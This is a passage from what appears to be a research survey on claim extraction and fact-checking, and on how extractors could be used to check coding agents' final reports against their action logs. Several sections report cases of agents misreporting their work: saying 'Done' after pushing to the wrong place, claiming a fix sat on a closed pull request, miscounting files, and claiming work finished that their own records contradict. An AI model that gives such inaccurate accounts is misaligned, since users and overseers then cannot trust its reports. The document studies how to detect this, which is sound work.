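The extraction prompt lists governance reforms and leadership plans as eligible claims, but it also includes instructions to skip boilerplate and leave out anything the model is unsure about. The models may have skipped statements about the board's goals because they read a lot like boilerplate. When the researchers supplied the claims and asked only for the category, the models handled this group about as well as some of the others, so the difficulty seems to be finding the claims.

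Llama 3.1 8B's recall is nearly the same in every category, but it found many claims by marking a large share of the document. Its precision is 2%, roughly what it would get by marking passages at random, because claims make up only about 2% of the text in the filings.

These recall rates don't transfer to agents' reports. The filings averaged more than 200,000 tokens, and the models had to pick out one kind of statement from accounting and legal text. The low precision also overstates the models' errors, because the prompt allowed some statements that the annotators hadn't kept.

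Overall recall can hide the loss of a rare kind of claim in agents' reports too. Organization and culture claims were only 9% of the total, so if GPT-6 Luna had missed them all, its overall recall would have fallen by just four points, from 73% to 69%. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, about 5% of the claims were about something the agent had not done. An extractor could drop all of these, including every "I did not change the database schema", and still have about 95% recall. Evaluators should publish recall separately for actions, outcomes, non-actions and admissions, even if they need to collect extra reports to have enough of the rarer kinds.

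Kannan and colleagues also list eight types of error, several of which are ways for content to go missing. Besides omitting a claim completely, a model may:

- **Return part of it.** One company gave targets of 35% for a profit margin and $2,900 for sales per square foot. GPT-6 Luna returned a passage saying that sales per square foot might fluctuate, without either number.
- **Merge it with another claim.** A forecast about competition and one about advertising became a single claim. A checker that gave the pair one verdict could hide the failure of one behind the success of the other.
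- **Join passages that aren't next to each other.** GPT-6 Luna combined the beginning of one sentence about a pay committee with the end of a later one. This skipped six units of text and lost the action the committee was going to take.
- **Run out of room.** Nemotron 3 Nano 4B reached its output limit partway through a list, so anything after that point was missing.

The first type can also inflate recall. The passage without the two targets shared enough words with the annotators' version that the claim counted as found. The last type is easy to detect, because the software running the model records when the model hits the limit. A system that checks agents' reports should reject a truncated list and run the extraction again.

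The remaining types are disagreements about what counts as a claim, differences in how finely to divide the text, and wrong categories.

### Missing from the list or missing from the report

Researchers also use "recall" for a different question, which is whether the writer left out facts that the text should have included. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call this factual recall. The two measures have different denominators:

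extraction recall = claims in the text that the extractor captured ÷ claims in the text

factual recall = relevant facts that the text includes ÷ relevant facts in outside sources

To measure factual recall, Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents about a question, use a language model to extract facts from them, and merge the duplicates. A judge then decides whether a chatbot's answer covers each fact. GPT-4o mini's biographies covered 9.1% of the reference facts on average, and its answers to another set of factual questions covered 42.6%. These low scores reflect what the chatbot's answers contained, and would be the same even if the extractor captured every claim in those answers.

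For an agent's report, the outside source is the action log. Suppose the agent in the login-bug example had also deleted an old backup and not mentioned it. Factual recall would be lower, but extraction recall wouldn't change, because the report contains no claim about the backup to extract. If the extractor drops "I did not change the database schema", extraction recall falls through no fault of the agent.

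A test can't distinguish facts the extractor dropped from facts the report never included if its judge looks for each fact only on the list of extracted claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's count of reported actions had this problem. Jafari and colleagues mention both the extracted claims and the statements in the answer itself when describing their coverage check. To separate the two kinds of missing facts, the judge should read the agent's report.

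Their reference facts have a related problem, because they come from VeriScore's extraction method. If that method misses as much in retrieved documents as it did in Metropolitansky and Larson's test, many relevant facts never reach the reference list, and the score doesn't penalize a writer for leaving them out. The score could be too high or too low, depending on whether writers tend to mention the same facts that the extractor picks up.

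One part of their method would be useful for extraction recall as well. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for its importance to the topic. The researchers combine the two ratings into a weight, then calculate:

weighted recall = total weight of covered facts ÷ total weight of all facts

In the login-bug example, a team might decide that the admission about staging matters three times as much as any other verifiable element. The extractor captured two elements, each with a weight of 1, out of a total weight of 7, so its recall falls from 40% to 29%. The team should set the weights before it sees any extractor's output and publish the unweighted figure too, since another team could reasonably choose different weights.

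## Measuring claims distorted by missing context

A claim can follow from a report and still mislead a checker because it has lost the context that limited its meaning. In the older test for this, people judge whether the claim stands alone and keeps its original meaning. Wanner and colleagues list the four kinds of edit that Choi and colleagues (2021) use to meet this standard. An editor can replace a pronoun or complete a name, remove a linking word such as "however", tie the sentence to its setting, or add background information. If an agent writes "However, it passes now", an editor would delete "However", replace "it" with "the login test", and perhaps add "after the fix to the session code".

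Metropolitansky and Larson object that people find this standard hard to apply consistently, and that the resulting judgements don't show whether a claim is fit for fact-checking. They give the example of a sentence describing a podcast episode on electric vehicles, where the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. An extractor might return "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim has a full name and no pronouns, so it seems to stand alone. But a fact-checker may find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was correct.

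The standard can also reject claims that would cause no trouble. A claim that "the court" helped Bush become president by halting the Florida recount doesn't name the court, but it could only be the US Supreme Court.

### Comparing verdicts on two versions

Metropolitansky and Larson's alternative is to restore the missing context and see whether the verdict changes. The test has three steps:

1. A language model writes the fullest version of the claim it can, using the question and the surrounding text, or decides that nothing is missing. The full version has to entail the short one. For the podcast claim, it would add the episode, the host and the topic.
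2. A search program looks for evidence for each version separately.
3. A judge decides whether each version's evidence supports it. If the short claim passes, the judge also checks the full version against the short claim's evidence.

Nobody has to decide how much context is enough, because the model simply adds as much as it can. The judge can skip the extra check when the short claim fails, since evidence that doesn't support the short claim can't support a longer one that entails it. That leaves seven possible outcomes:

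| Outcome | Short claim, its own evidence | Full claim, its own evidence | Full claim, short claim's evidence | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Claim already complete | No test needed | No test needed | Yes |
| 2 | Supported | Supported | Supported | Yes |
| 3 | Supported | Supported | Not supported | No |
| 4 | Supported | Not supported | Supported | Yes |
| 5 | Supported | Not supported | Not supported | No |
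| 6 | Not supported | Supported | Not checked | No |
| 7 | Not supported | Not supported | Not checked | Yes |

In outcomes 5 and 6, the short and full claims get different verdicts. In outcome 5, the short claim passes and the full one fails, so the missing context may have hidden a false statement. In outcome 6, the John Smith case, the short claim fails although the writer's actual statement passes.

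In outcome 3, both versions pass, but the short claim passes on evidence about something else. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, a sentence calls Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies, and an extractor reduces it to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might find a building architect named John Miller. The verdict would be right, but the citation would lead a user to a source about the wrong man.

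Outcome 4 is acceptable because the search for the short claim found evidence for both versions, which makes the short claim more useful. Outcome 7 is acceptable because the verdicts agree. Accepting outcome 7 is lenient, since the verdicts also agree when neither search finds anything.

### Small differences between extractors

Metropolitansky and Larson tested 49,791 claims from the four methods they had already compared on entailment and coverage. They left out claims that had failed the entailment check, so any faults they found were ones the check had missed. They used two search setups. With Google, a model wrote five queries per claim, refining them as it went, and kept the top three results from each. With Bing, it wrote one query per claim and kept three results.

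| Method | Already complete | Right verdict, wrong evidence (Google) | Verdict flips (Google) | Acceptable (Google) | Acceptable (Bing) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimify | 16.3% | 7.9% | 11.5% | 80.6% | 80.5% |
| DnD | 12.9% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| SAFE | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| VeriScore | 13.2% | 9.8% | 11.9% | 78.3% | 79.3% |

(The column for verdict flips adds outcomes 5 and 6.)

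Claimify has the highest score with both search engines, but its lead is only about two percentage points, and its lead over VeriScore with Bing could be due to chance (p = 0.159). Under every method, the verdict flips for more than one claim in nine. For Claimify, that is about 1,300 claims, or three per chatbot answer, while only 124 of its claims failed the entailment check. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that missing context is a much bigger problem for Claimify than invention.

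Part of Claimify's lead comes from having more claims that were already complete, which count as acceptable without a search. Among the claims that lacked some context, the verdict flipped for 14% to 15% under all four methods. Claimify and VeriScore have nearly the same overall flip rate, and most of the gap between them comes from claims that passed based on the wrong evidence. A team that needs verdicts but not citations would see little difference between the two on this test.

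The gaps were wider when Metropolitansky and Larson used Mistral Large and Bing. Claimify scored 80.3%, VeriScore 79.2%, SAFE 74.6% and DnD 73.8%. With GPT-4o, removing Claimify's disambiguation stage made no significant difference (80.9% without it, 80.5% with it). A likely reason is that a wrong guess about an ambiguous sentence often produces a claim that the text doesn't entail, and the test had already excluded those claims.

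### How many of the flips are real

Search results vary, so some verdicts would flip even if the missing context made no difference. Outcome 4, in which the full claim's search missed support that the short claim's search had found, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It occurred for 5% to 6% of claims with Google. If the short claim's evidence had also lacked one of the added details, the same failed search would have produced outcome 5 and counted as a flip.

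The judge's instructions also make full versions more likely to fail. Metropolitansky and Larson told the judge to reject a statement if the evidence left any element unsupported. This rule is sensible for long claims, but it gives a version with five details five ways to fail, and the judge saw only short snippets from the search results. Some flips in outcome 5 may therefore mean only that the snippets left out a detail, such as a podcast's name.

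Outcome 6 is also ambiguous. The full version entails the short one, so evidence for the full version would also have supported the short claim if the search had found it. The missing context may have misdirected the search, or the search may have missed the evidence by chance.

Running each short claim through the search and the judge twice could help separate these causes. If 5% of verdicts changed even with the same wording, a flip rate of 12% would be much less alarming. The published tables include no such control. The close agreement between the Google and Bing totals doesn't replace it, because different claims could have flipped with each search engine.

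The full versions add a little more noise to the measurement. Metropolitansky and Larson checked 80 of the model's outputs by hand and found that 76 were valid. Of the four invalid outputs, three included outside knowledge, such as a remark that conventional fossil-fuel vehicles have internal combustion engines. The fourth still lacked context because it called a Pulitzer Prize category "new" without saying that this meant new since the prize began in 1917.

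These problems affect all four methods, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the flip rate. The true rate is probably lower than 11.5%, although outcome 7 could hide some real cases where both searches failed.

### When added context does harm

Putting every available detail into every claim to avoid losing context can make true claims harder to verify. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) discuss a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because more than one person has that name, so the claim should say "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer". Adding her date of birth and club would identify her more precisely, but few documents about her mention her birthday. A checker could then reject a true claim about the medal because it couldn't confirm her date of birth.

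They propose two criteria. A claim should identify its subject and events well enough to keep its original meaning, and it should add as little as possible. Among the versions that meet the first criterion, the best is the one that the most documents would support. By this rule, "rugby player" is usually a better description than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys".

To measure the harm from excess detail, Gunjal and Durrett had a model add context to 812 short claims from ChatGPT's answers, then looked for rewritten claims that contained two or more facts. For instance, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim that the compilation album *Blackpink in Your Area* was released in 2018. They then generated an article that supported the other facts but not the extra one, in this case that the album is a compilation. If the checker accepted the short claim but rejected the longer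 one, the claim had lost its support because of the added detail.

This happened to 3.9% of claims with SAFE's rewriting prompt and 13.4% with a simpler prompt. Gunjal and Durrett then read these cases and judged many of the additions necessary, such as "In the US" before a statement that all taxes are due by April 15. That left 1.7% and 9.6% of claims with excessive detail. At those rates, a biography with 35 facts would have roughly one to three such claims.

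Too little context did more harm in their other experiment, which deliberately used 726 claims about people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for the short facts and between 73.4% and 76.2% for the three ways of adding context. Gunjal and Durrett's method scored 74.7%, slightly below the simple prompt, but it was the best at rejecting unsupported claims. When they checked 25 claims by hand, they judged 52% of the method's versions both clear and minimal, against 24% for SAFE's prompt and 16% for the simple one.

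To decide whether a name is ambiguous, Metropolitansky and Larson ask the model whether several people share it. They point out that relying on the model's own knowledge could introduce errors. For agents' reports, the model usually wouldn't have the necessary information at all, such as whether a private project contains one file called config.yaml or six. Giving the extractor a list of the project's file names would help without revealing what the agent had done.

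### Keeping the context separate from the claim

Another approach, used by DnDScore, is to give the checker the context without asking it to verify that context. Wanner and colleagues first measured how adding context affects FActScore, and found that replacing each short claim with a self-contained version changed about 19% of verdicts. Most of these went from false to true, often because a name had replaced a pronoun. The Claimify comparison found a lower rate, 11.5% to 13.0%, partly because all four methods it tested had already tried to restore context, while the short claims here still contained words like "he" and "she".

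About 3% of verdicts changed from true to false. The checker had accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper", but rejected the longer claim that Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote for Wesleyan University's newspaper. In another case, the added context was wrong. The short claim was only that Fuerza Guerrera, a Mexican wrestler, had begun his wrestling career. The longer one gave another wrestler's name as his real name, and the checker rejected it. With DnDScore, the checker accepted the short claim again.

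Errors in the background can then go unnoticed. One of the paper's examples of helpful context identifies Prince Daniel of Sweden as a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. He is actually Carl Philip's brother-in-law, but both FActScore and DnDScore accepted the claim that he belongs to the royal family. In an agent's report, a mistake in the background could matter more than the claim itself. For example, a checker that verifies "the tests pass" but treats "on the production server" as background might never confirm where the tests ran.

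*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates the core of a claim from its context and checks both. It stores the core as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches each piece of context as a labelled qualifier. The sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" has the core (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. About two in five of the extracted facts had at least one qualifier.

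The checker marks which parts are wrong, and each part counts as one unit:

TriQuaScore = supported units ÷ all units

If only the year is wrong, TriQua gives the sentence about France two out of three, while VeriScore would put everything in one claim and give it zero. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's average error against human scores was 0.082 and VeriScore's was 0.090 when both used the largest Qwen3.5 model. Scoring each fact as a whole raised TriQua's error to 0.092, so the improvement depends on counting the parts separately. The human scores also counted small facts, which probably favours a measure that does the same.

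Liu and colleagues also checked the extracted facts directly, using two language models as judges. On a harder set of long answers, the text entailed about 98% of TriQua's facts and 96% to 97% of VeriScore's. VeriScore's claims stood alone more often, at 97% to 98% compared with 94% to 95% for TriQua's, but a manual check by Liu and colleagues found that VeriScore sometimes added context that wasn't in the source. They used the older test for standing alone, which covers whether a claim's references are resolved and not whether a verdict would change. The judges agreed only moderately on whether TriQua had misused a qualifier (a kappa of about 0.4), so small differences between methods don't mean much.

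Checking every part of a claim can also make the system too strict. On a collection of short claims supplied with evidence, TriQua had an F1 score of 83.5 with a mid-sized Qwen model, while the same model scored 87.6 when it judged the claims without splitting them. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to true claims that TriQua rejected because one part had failed.

For agents' reports, TriQua's labels seem more useful than its score. If an agent says it ran a migration on the production database and the log shows that it ran on a test copy, only one qualifier is wrong, but the statement shouldn't count as partly correct. It is also unsafe to store hedges and negations as qualifiers. For example, storing "should work on staging" as (script, works on, staging) with "expected" attached turns the agent's prediction into an assertion.

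### A version of the test for action logs

The comparison of verdicts could be adapted to agents' reports by replacing the web search with the action log. This is a proposal, and the logs in the examples are made up. In the login-bug example, the agent wrote that all 14 tests in the auth module pass, and the extractor returned "All tests pass". Suppose the log shows those 14 tests passing and two tests in the billing module failing. The log then contradicts the extracted claim but supports "All 14 tests in the auth module pass", which is outcome 6. Without the comparison, a user would see an honest agent accused of making a false report.

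Metropolitansky and Larson's procedure would have excluded this claim because the report doesn't entail it. Their first step also requires the full version to entail the short one, but it doesn't, for the same reason. A test for agents' reports should include such claims if they come from a real statement, since they are among the most damaging distortions. It should then always check the full version against the short claim's evidence, because the shortcut that skips this check relies on entailment.

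The model that writes the full version should see the report and the user's request but not the log, for the same reason as the extractor. If the log is short enough, the judge can read all of it for both versions, which removes the noise from searching. Both versions are then judged on the same evidence, so outcomes 3 and 4 can't occur if the judge is consistent. Running the judge twice on the same claim would show how consistent it is.

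Five kinds of context seem most important for agents' claims:

| Missing context | What the agent wrote | Short claim | What the log shows | Short claim's verdict | Full claim's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | I deleted the temporary copy of the users table | The agent deleted the users table | A command deleting only the copy | Not supported | Supported |
| Scope | All 14 tests in the auth module pass | All tests pass | Auth tests passing, billing tests failing | Not supported | Supported |
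| Version | The program builds on Python 3.13 | The program builds | A successful build on Python 3.12 only | Supported | Not supported |
| Time | The tests passed after my last edit | The tests passed | One passing run, before the last edit | Supported | Not supported |
| Hedge | The migration script should work on staging | The migration script works on staging | No run on staging | Not supported | Not supported |

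When an extracted claim drops the object or the scope, the agent looks worse than it is. In the version and time examples, the agent's statement was wrong, and the shortened claim hides the error. Those two shortened claims also pass an entailment check, so a team that measures only entailment would miss the distortions.

A missing time is hard to detect because the sentence may contain no unclear words. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which leaves out when this happened. In an agent's report, a reasonable default is that a statement such as "the tests pass" describes the work as the agent left it, as it normally does. The judge should therefore look at the last relevant run and check whether the agent changed anything afterwards.

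The full version should contain only details that the log could record. If the user's request mentions that customers complained about the login bug on Monday, adding this to "The agent fixed the login bug" would give the judge a detail it can't confirm.

The test fails for the hedge because a log can't support a prediction. Neither version passes, so the pair counts as outcome 7, which is classed as acceptable. To catch this distortion, the judge needs a third verdict for statements that can't be checked. A pair would then count as distorted if the agent's statement was uncheckable and the extractor had turned it into a factual claim.

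Outcome 7 would probably also be common for statements about results, since logs often lack the evidence to confirm them. An extractor could then score well on reports for which the log contains little evidence. Evaluators should therefore also give the flip rate among incomplete claims with at least one supported version. In the published Google results, this rate is about 15% to 17% for all four methods.

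## Error rates measured on text written by agents

Very few researchers have tested a claim extractor on text that agents wrote. Four studies from 2026 give an error rate. Three used research reports or forecasts, and the fourth used plans that coding agents write while they work. There seems to be no published error rate for the message a coding agent sends its user at the end of a job.

### How agents' writing differs

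A coding agent writes mainly about its own work, and much of its meaning depends on context outside the sentence, unlike a chatbot's answer about emerging markets, which consists mostly of full sentences about the world. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done." The user had wanted the merge to reach a particular pull request (a set of proposed changes awaiting review), but the agent had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request was still out of date. An extractor that turned "Done" into "The agent merged and pushed the changes" would produce a true claim but miss the false one implied by "Done", that the pull request had been updated.

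References to earlier conversation cause similar trouble. Another agent said that its fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request had closed over an hour before the fix existed. To check this claim, a program needs to know which pull request and which version of the code the agent meant, and the report may give neither.

Counts often appear in shorthand. The agent that miscounted its to-do files wrote "Pending todos: 6 → 14", which an extractor could easily turn into "The agent created 14 to-do items". Other counts appear above a list, as in "7 locations updated", where one of the seven was a chart button that the agent hadn't changed. If the extractor keeps the total and drops the list, the checker won't know which locations to inspect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found counts such as "added 62 new tests" that nothing in the session could confirm.

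Tables are hard for methods that work sentence by sentence. Suppose a report has a table with the headings "Module", "Passed" and "Failed", and a row containing "auth", "14" and "0". The row expresses a claim only when read with the headings. If the extractor confuses the last two columns, it will report fourteen failures.

Sometimes the subject of an agent's sentence is a piece of code. One agent wrote that a function called resumeSession "filters out sessions whose IDs are in the main set". The agent had added the filter, but under one condition the program never used it. An extractor looking for statements about what the agent did might skip this sentence because it doesn't mention the agent. Such omissions could matter, since Yang and colleagues classified 42 of the 339 unfaithful claims they studied as faulty technical explanations, which often concern tools or code.

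Dropping a short qualifying phrase can also make an accurate claim misleading. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. When building from scratch, the coding agents could try their work on two sample cases before a final test on six hidden ones. In the runs that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the samples, the finished agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. If a report said "The new agent scores 92 on the sample cases" and the extractor dropped the last four words, the claim would become very misleading. But Wang and colleagues also saw coding agents claim to have finished work when their own records contradicted this. An overstatement in the extracted list may therefore come from the agent or the extractor, and an evaluator has to read the report to tell which.

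### Research reports

A deep research system is an agent that searches the web and writes a long report with citations. Its claims are mostly about the world, as in a chatbot's answer, but the text is longer and the source for a claim may be cited several paragraphs away. In *DEER*, a benchmark for these systems, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that only 62.5% of the claims that needed outside evidence had a citation in the same sentence.

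To test extraction, human evaluators went through two randomly chosen reports sentence by sentence and listed 728 claims, splitting compound sentences and replacing pronouns with names. The extractor read each full report but extracted claims from only 10 or 20 sentences at a time. GPT-5 judged whether the extracted claims contained the core information of each claim on the human list.

| Extractor | Sentences per batch | Claims per paragraph | Human-listed claims covered |
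| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | No batches | 7.22 | Reference list |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 7.91 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 7.06 | 92.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 5.54 | 92.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 5.19 | 90.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 covered 91.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 91.2%. Doubling the batch size raised the number of claims GPT-5.2 missed from about 27 to 53, perhaps because a model is more likely to skip a claim when it has more sentences to process.

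GPT-5-mini covered 91% of the 728 claims that people listed, although it returned only 5.19 claims per paragraph and people listed 7.22. At that rate, it would have returned about 523 claims from the same text. If each extracted claim could cover only one listed claim, recall could not have exceeded 72% (5.19 ÷ 7.22). At least 19 percentage points of its recall must therefore come from extracted claims that each covered two or more listed ones.

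A merged claim might be "Multi-junction solar cells exceed 45% efficiency because they layer different semiconductors". The human list would have separate claims for the efficiency and its cause, and the judge would count both as covered. The extractor has dropped nothing, but it hasn't separated the claims as instructed. The recall figure fairly measures whether the content survived, but it is a poor guide to whether a checker could test each part.

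The judge may also overlook lost details, because a standard of "core information" could let it accept a claim without its date or a qualifier such as "up to". When Metropolitansky and Larson hand-checked GPT-4o in a similar role, nearly all its mistakes were in the extractor's favour. Han and colleagues used a newer judge but didn't publish a comparable hand check of its coverage decisions, so the true recall could be a few points lower than reported.

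The study measured extraction by recall and by the number of claims per paragraph, and neither can reveal invented claims. If an extractor drops one claim and invents another, the count stays the same. With batches of 10, GPT-5.2 would have returned about 800 claims and covered about 700 of those that people had listed. The surplus of roughly a hundred could consist of finer splits, valid claims that people overlooked, or inventions. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that most of a similar surplus from scientific abstracts was valid, but nobody seems to have checked this one.

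The extraction prompt could also lead a model to give the checker opinions with no clear subject, which the recall score wouldn't show. One of the prompt's worked examples has a sentence about green spaces cooling cities, followed by "This is crucial." The example answer lists "This is crucial" as a separate claim, without saying what "this" is, and marks it as something the cited source could support. The human evaluators, by contrast, had replaced pronouns.

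Some extracted claims never reach the checker. The model call that extracts claims also sorts them into six types, and only three of those types are checked. If the model wrongly labels a claim as common knowledge, the effect is the same as dropping it. GPT-5-mini's F1 for separating claims that need checking from those that don't was 79% with the larger batches.

Han and colleagues estimate that their system can trace about 91% of the claims that need checking back to a source. This estimate accounts for mistakes in tracing citations, but apparently not for claims lost during extraction. If extraction loses 9% of the claims that need checking, the share falls to about 83%, and sorting errors would reduce it further.

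The paper describes the extraction as human-level, but the evidence is weak because it doesn't compare the extraction with a second person's list of the same claims. The test also covers only two reports, and errors tend to cluster within a report, so its 728 claims provide much less evidence than 728 independent claims would.

*TVIR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports that combine text and images, includes a broader hand check of 90 reports from nine systems. Precision and recall were both above 99% for pairs of a fact and its citation. Extracting these pairs is easier than finding every claim, because citations mark where to look and uncited statements don't count. In the reports that Han and colleagues studied, even a perfect extractor of such pairs would miss more than a third of the claims that needed checking.

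Results were much worse in *ForeSci* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can judge where a research field is heading. It splits their answers into claims and compares them with evidence from after a cutoff date. People checked the extraction on 240 answers and found precision of 0.78 to 0.86 and recall of 0.70 to 0.76. By this measure, 14 to 22% of the claims the extractor returned were wrong, and it missed 24 to 30% of the claims it should have found.

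Forecasts might be unusually hard to divide into claims. For example, an answer may predict that a method will spread if training costs fall, and give two reasons. People could reasonably disagree about whether this is one claim or four, and that disagreement would count against the extractor even if it had read the answer correctly. Coding agents' reports also include conditional statements, such as "this should work once you set the API key", so extractors may get similarly low scores on them.

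*HalluHard* (2026) checked its extractor on ordinary model answers by having two people independently extract the claims from ten responses. Only one of the extractor's 128 claims was wrong, and it missed nothing that the people found. It also found seven valid claims that one or both of them had overlooked. The benchmarks used different extractors and rules, so the gap between this result and *ForeSci*'s doesn't show how much harder it is to extract claims from agents' text.

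In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators independently labelled about 8,800 small units from 20 research sessions, with a kappa of 0.83. This high agreement shows that they applied the labels consistently, but it isn't an error rate, because it doesn't measure how often the software had split the text correctly. The researchers then used the settled labels to improve the evaluator over three rounds, after which it reached the level they call clean. If they measured that level on the same 20 sessions, it probably overstates how well the evaluator would do on new ones.

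### Coding agents' plans

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich provide the most direct evidence on coding agents. They compared what agents planned, did and reported in SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract planned actions from the agents' messages, such as "I'll read the config, then update the handler, then run the tests". When they checked 50 of the passages by hand, they found that 33 of the 171 extracted items weren't in the text and that the model had missed a clearly stated intention in nine passages.

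Most of the unsupported items were of two kinds. Sometimes Haiku inferred a planned step from the description of a fix. For example, if an agent wrote "The handler fails because it never closes the file", Haiku might list "Close the file" as something the agent said it would do. At other times, Haiku listed steps from a plan that the agent was only describing. If an agent summarizes a migration guide that says to back up a table and rename a column, those aren't necessarily the agent's own next steps.

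Many of these errors are closer to distorted claims than to invented ones, because they start from something in the text. The 19% error rate therefore covers both kinds. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 26%, even before allowing for clustering.

The researchers also give an F1 score of 0.814, but this isn't an ordinary F1. It combines two rates with different units:

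precision = 138 stated items ÷ 171 extracted items = 0.807

"recall" = 41 passages with no missed intention ÷ 50 passages = 0.820

Ordinary recall is the share of stated intentions that the extractor found. Calculating it requires the number of missed intentions, but the published figure only counts passages with at least one missed intention. The table shows what the ordinary scores would be for different numbers of missed intentions, assuming each of the 138 stated items corresponds to one intention.

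| Missed intentions in the nine passages | Average per passage | Ordinary recall | Ordinary F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 | 94% | 0.87 |
| 18 | 2 | 88% | 0.84 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 82% | 0.81 |
| 59 | 6.6 | 70% | 0.75 |

The ordinary F1 was probably a little higher than the published 0.814, since it would be lower only if the extractor missed more than three intentions per affected passage. It very likely also passed the 0.75 threshold that the researchers had set in advance. The unusual calculation matters more when comparing 0.814 with another extractor's F1.

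The choice of passages may be a bigger problem, because the check seems to have included only passages where Haiku found at least one planned action. Haiku found any in only 27.4% of the roughly 30,000 passages it read, and those averaged about 3.4 planned actions each. The 50 passages in the check also averaged 3.4, while a random sample of all the passages would have averaged about 0.9.

If so, it couldn't detect a plan that Haiku missed entirely. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that an empty list was the correct output for the other passages. That may well be true of most of them, since agents often write without stating a plan. But Haiku returned nearly 22,000 empty lists. If one in twenty was wrong, it would have missed the whole plan in over 1,000 passages.

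The 20,641 claims that Haiku extracted from the agents' final reports had no such check. They came from a different prompt, which asked for statements about what the agent had done, had not done or had achieved, so applying the 19% rate to them would be a guess. Past-tense reports may be easier to extract claims from than plans, because an extractor is less likely to mistake "I updated the handler" for an intention. But a final report often ends with suggestions, which an extractor could list as finished work.

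The researchers did hand-check the model that later compared claims with the log, and it agreed poorly with the human coding (kappa of 0.185).

### Coding agents' final reports

Yang and colleagues also used SWE-chat, but they annotated the final reports themselves. Their study comes closest to a test of extraction on such reports, though it was designed to measure something else. One author compared the claims in 435 reports with the agents' records, and another checked the annotations. They then tested FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, on most of those reports.

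The evaluation covers 2,356 claims in 409 reports. The researchers matched each of the detector's accusations to an annotated claim and recorded which claims had received one. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Annotated claim | Detector raised an alarm | Detector raised no alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithful | 421 | 63 |
| Faithful | 42 | 1,830 |

These counts don't separate extraction errors from judgement errors, so the 63 misses could come from either. A faithful claim is scored as correct whether the detector checks it correctly or overlooks it, so the detector could have dropped hundreds of the 1,830 faithful claims without lowering its score.

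The detector flagged 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims, so it must have found those in some form. If the matching was right, it dropped at most 63 unfaithful claims, or 13%. Unfaithful claims are the ones a checker most needs. The limit may not apply to faithful claims, because the detector was looking specifically for signs of misreporting.

Invented claims are even harder to see in these results. Suppose the detector attributed a statement to the agent that wasn't in the report, then flagged it as the agent's fabrication. The scoring checks only whether each annotated claim received an alarm, and this alarm would match none of them, so it apparently wouldn't count as a mistake. The 90.9% precision is the share of alarms on real claims that were correct, so an extractor that invented claims could still achieve it.

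The published examples don't show where the detector's misses came from. In one, an agent claimed to have built an entity list with "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference. A simpler baseline using the same model found no clear unfaithful claims in that part of the report, and its answer doesn't show whether it checked the phrase.

In the other example, FaithDetector wrongly flagged a claim that an installation command had generated a file. The file had been absent beforehand and the command had succeeded, but the detector required a later record confirming that the file existed. The detector had found the right claim, so the error was clearly in how it judged that claim.

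The baseline caught about 289 of the 484 unfaithful claims. It was asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report, but wasn't told what types to look for. FaithDetector may have done better because its list of error types led it to examine more claims, or because it judged the same claims more carefully. Comparing the claims each method examined would help separate these explanations.

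Dropped claims affect scores for whole reports even less. Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Suppose an extractor dropped 13% of unfaithful claims at random and the checker judged the rest perfectly. The checker would still flag more than 94% of these reports, missing only about nine. In reports with several unfaithful claims, a user would usually see a warning but might not learn about all of them.

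The human annotations may also have gaps. Yang and colleagues say they may have missed some unfaithful reports because nobody extracted the relevant claims, and they suggest reviewing the original text beyond the extracted claims. The true share of unfaithful reports could therefore be higher than 37.24%. If the annotators and the detector tended to overlook the same statements, the evaluation would also miss those errors.

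The number of claims per report is another reason to be cautious. Yang and colleagues' evaluation has about 5.8 claims per report, even after excluding those they couldn't resolve, while Haiku extracted about 3.8 per report from the same collection of sessions. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of reports and from the rules for what counts as a claim, since Yang and colleagues counted technical explanations that Haiku's prompt may have excluded. But Haiku may also have dropped many claims. Running both procedures on the same reports would show how much of the gap is due to omissions.

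### Comparing the results

The available checks measure different things, and few of them cover both dropped and unfaithful claims.

| Study | Text | Checked sample | Dropped claims | Invented or distorted claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Han and colleagues | Research reports | 2 reports, 728 claims | 4% to 9% | Not measured |
| *TVIR* | Cited facts in research reports | 90 reports | Under 1% | Under 1% |
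| *ForeSci* | Research forecasts | 240 answers | 24% to 30% | 14% to 22%, perhaps including valid claims |
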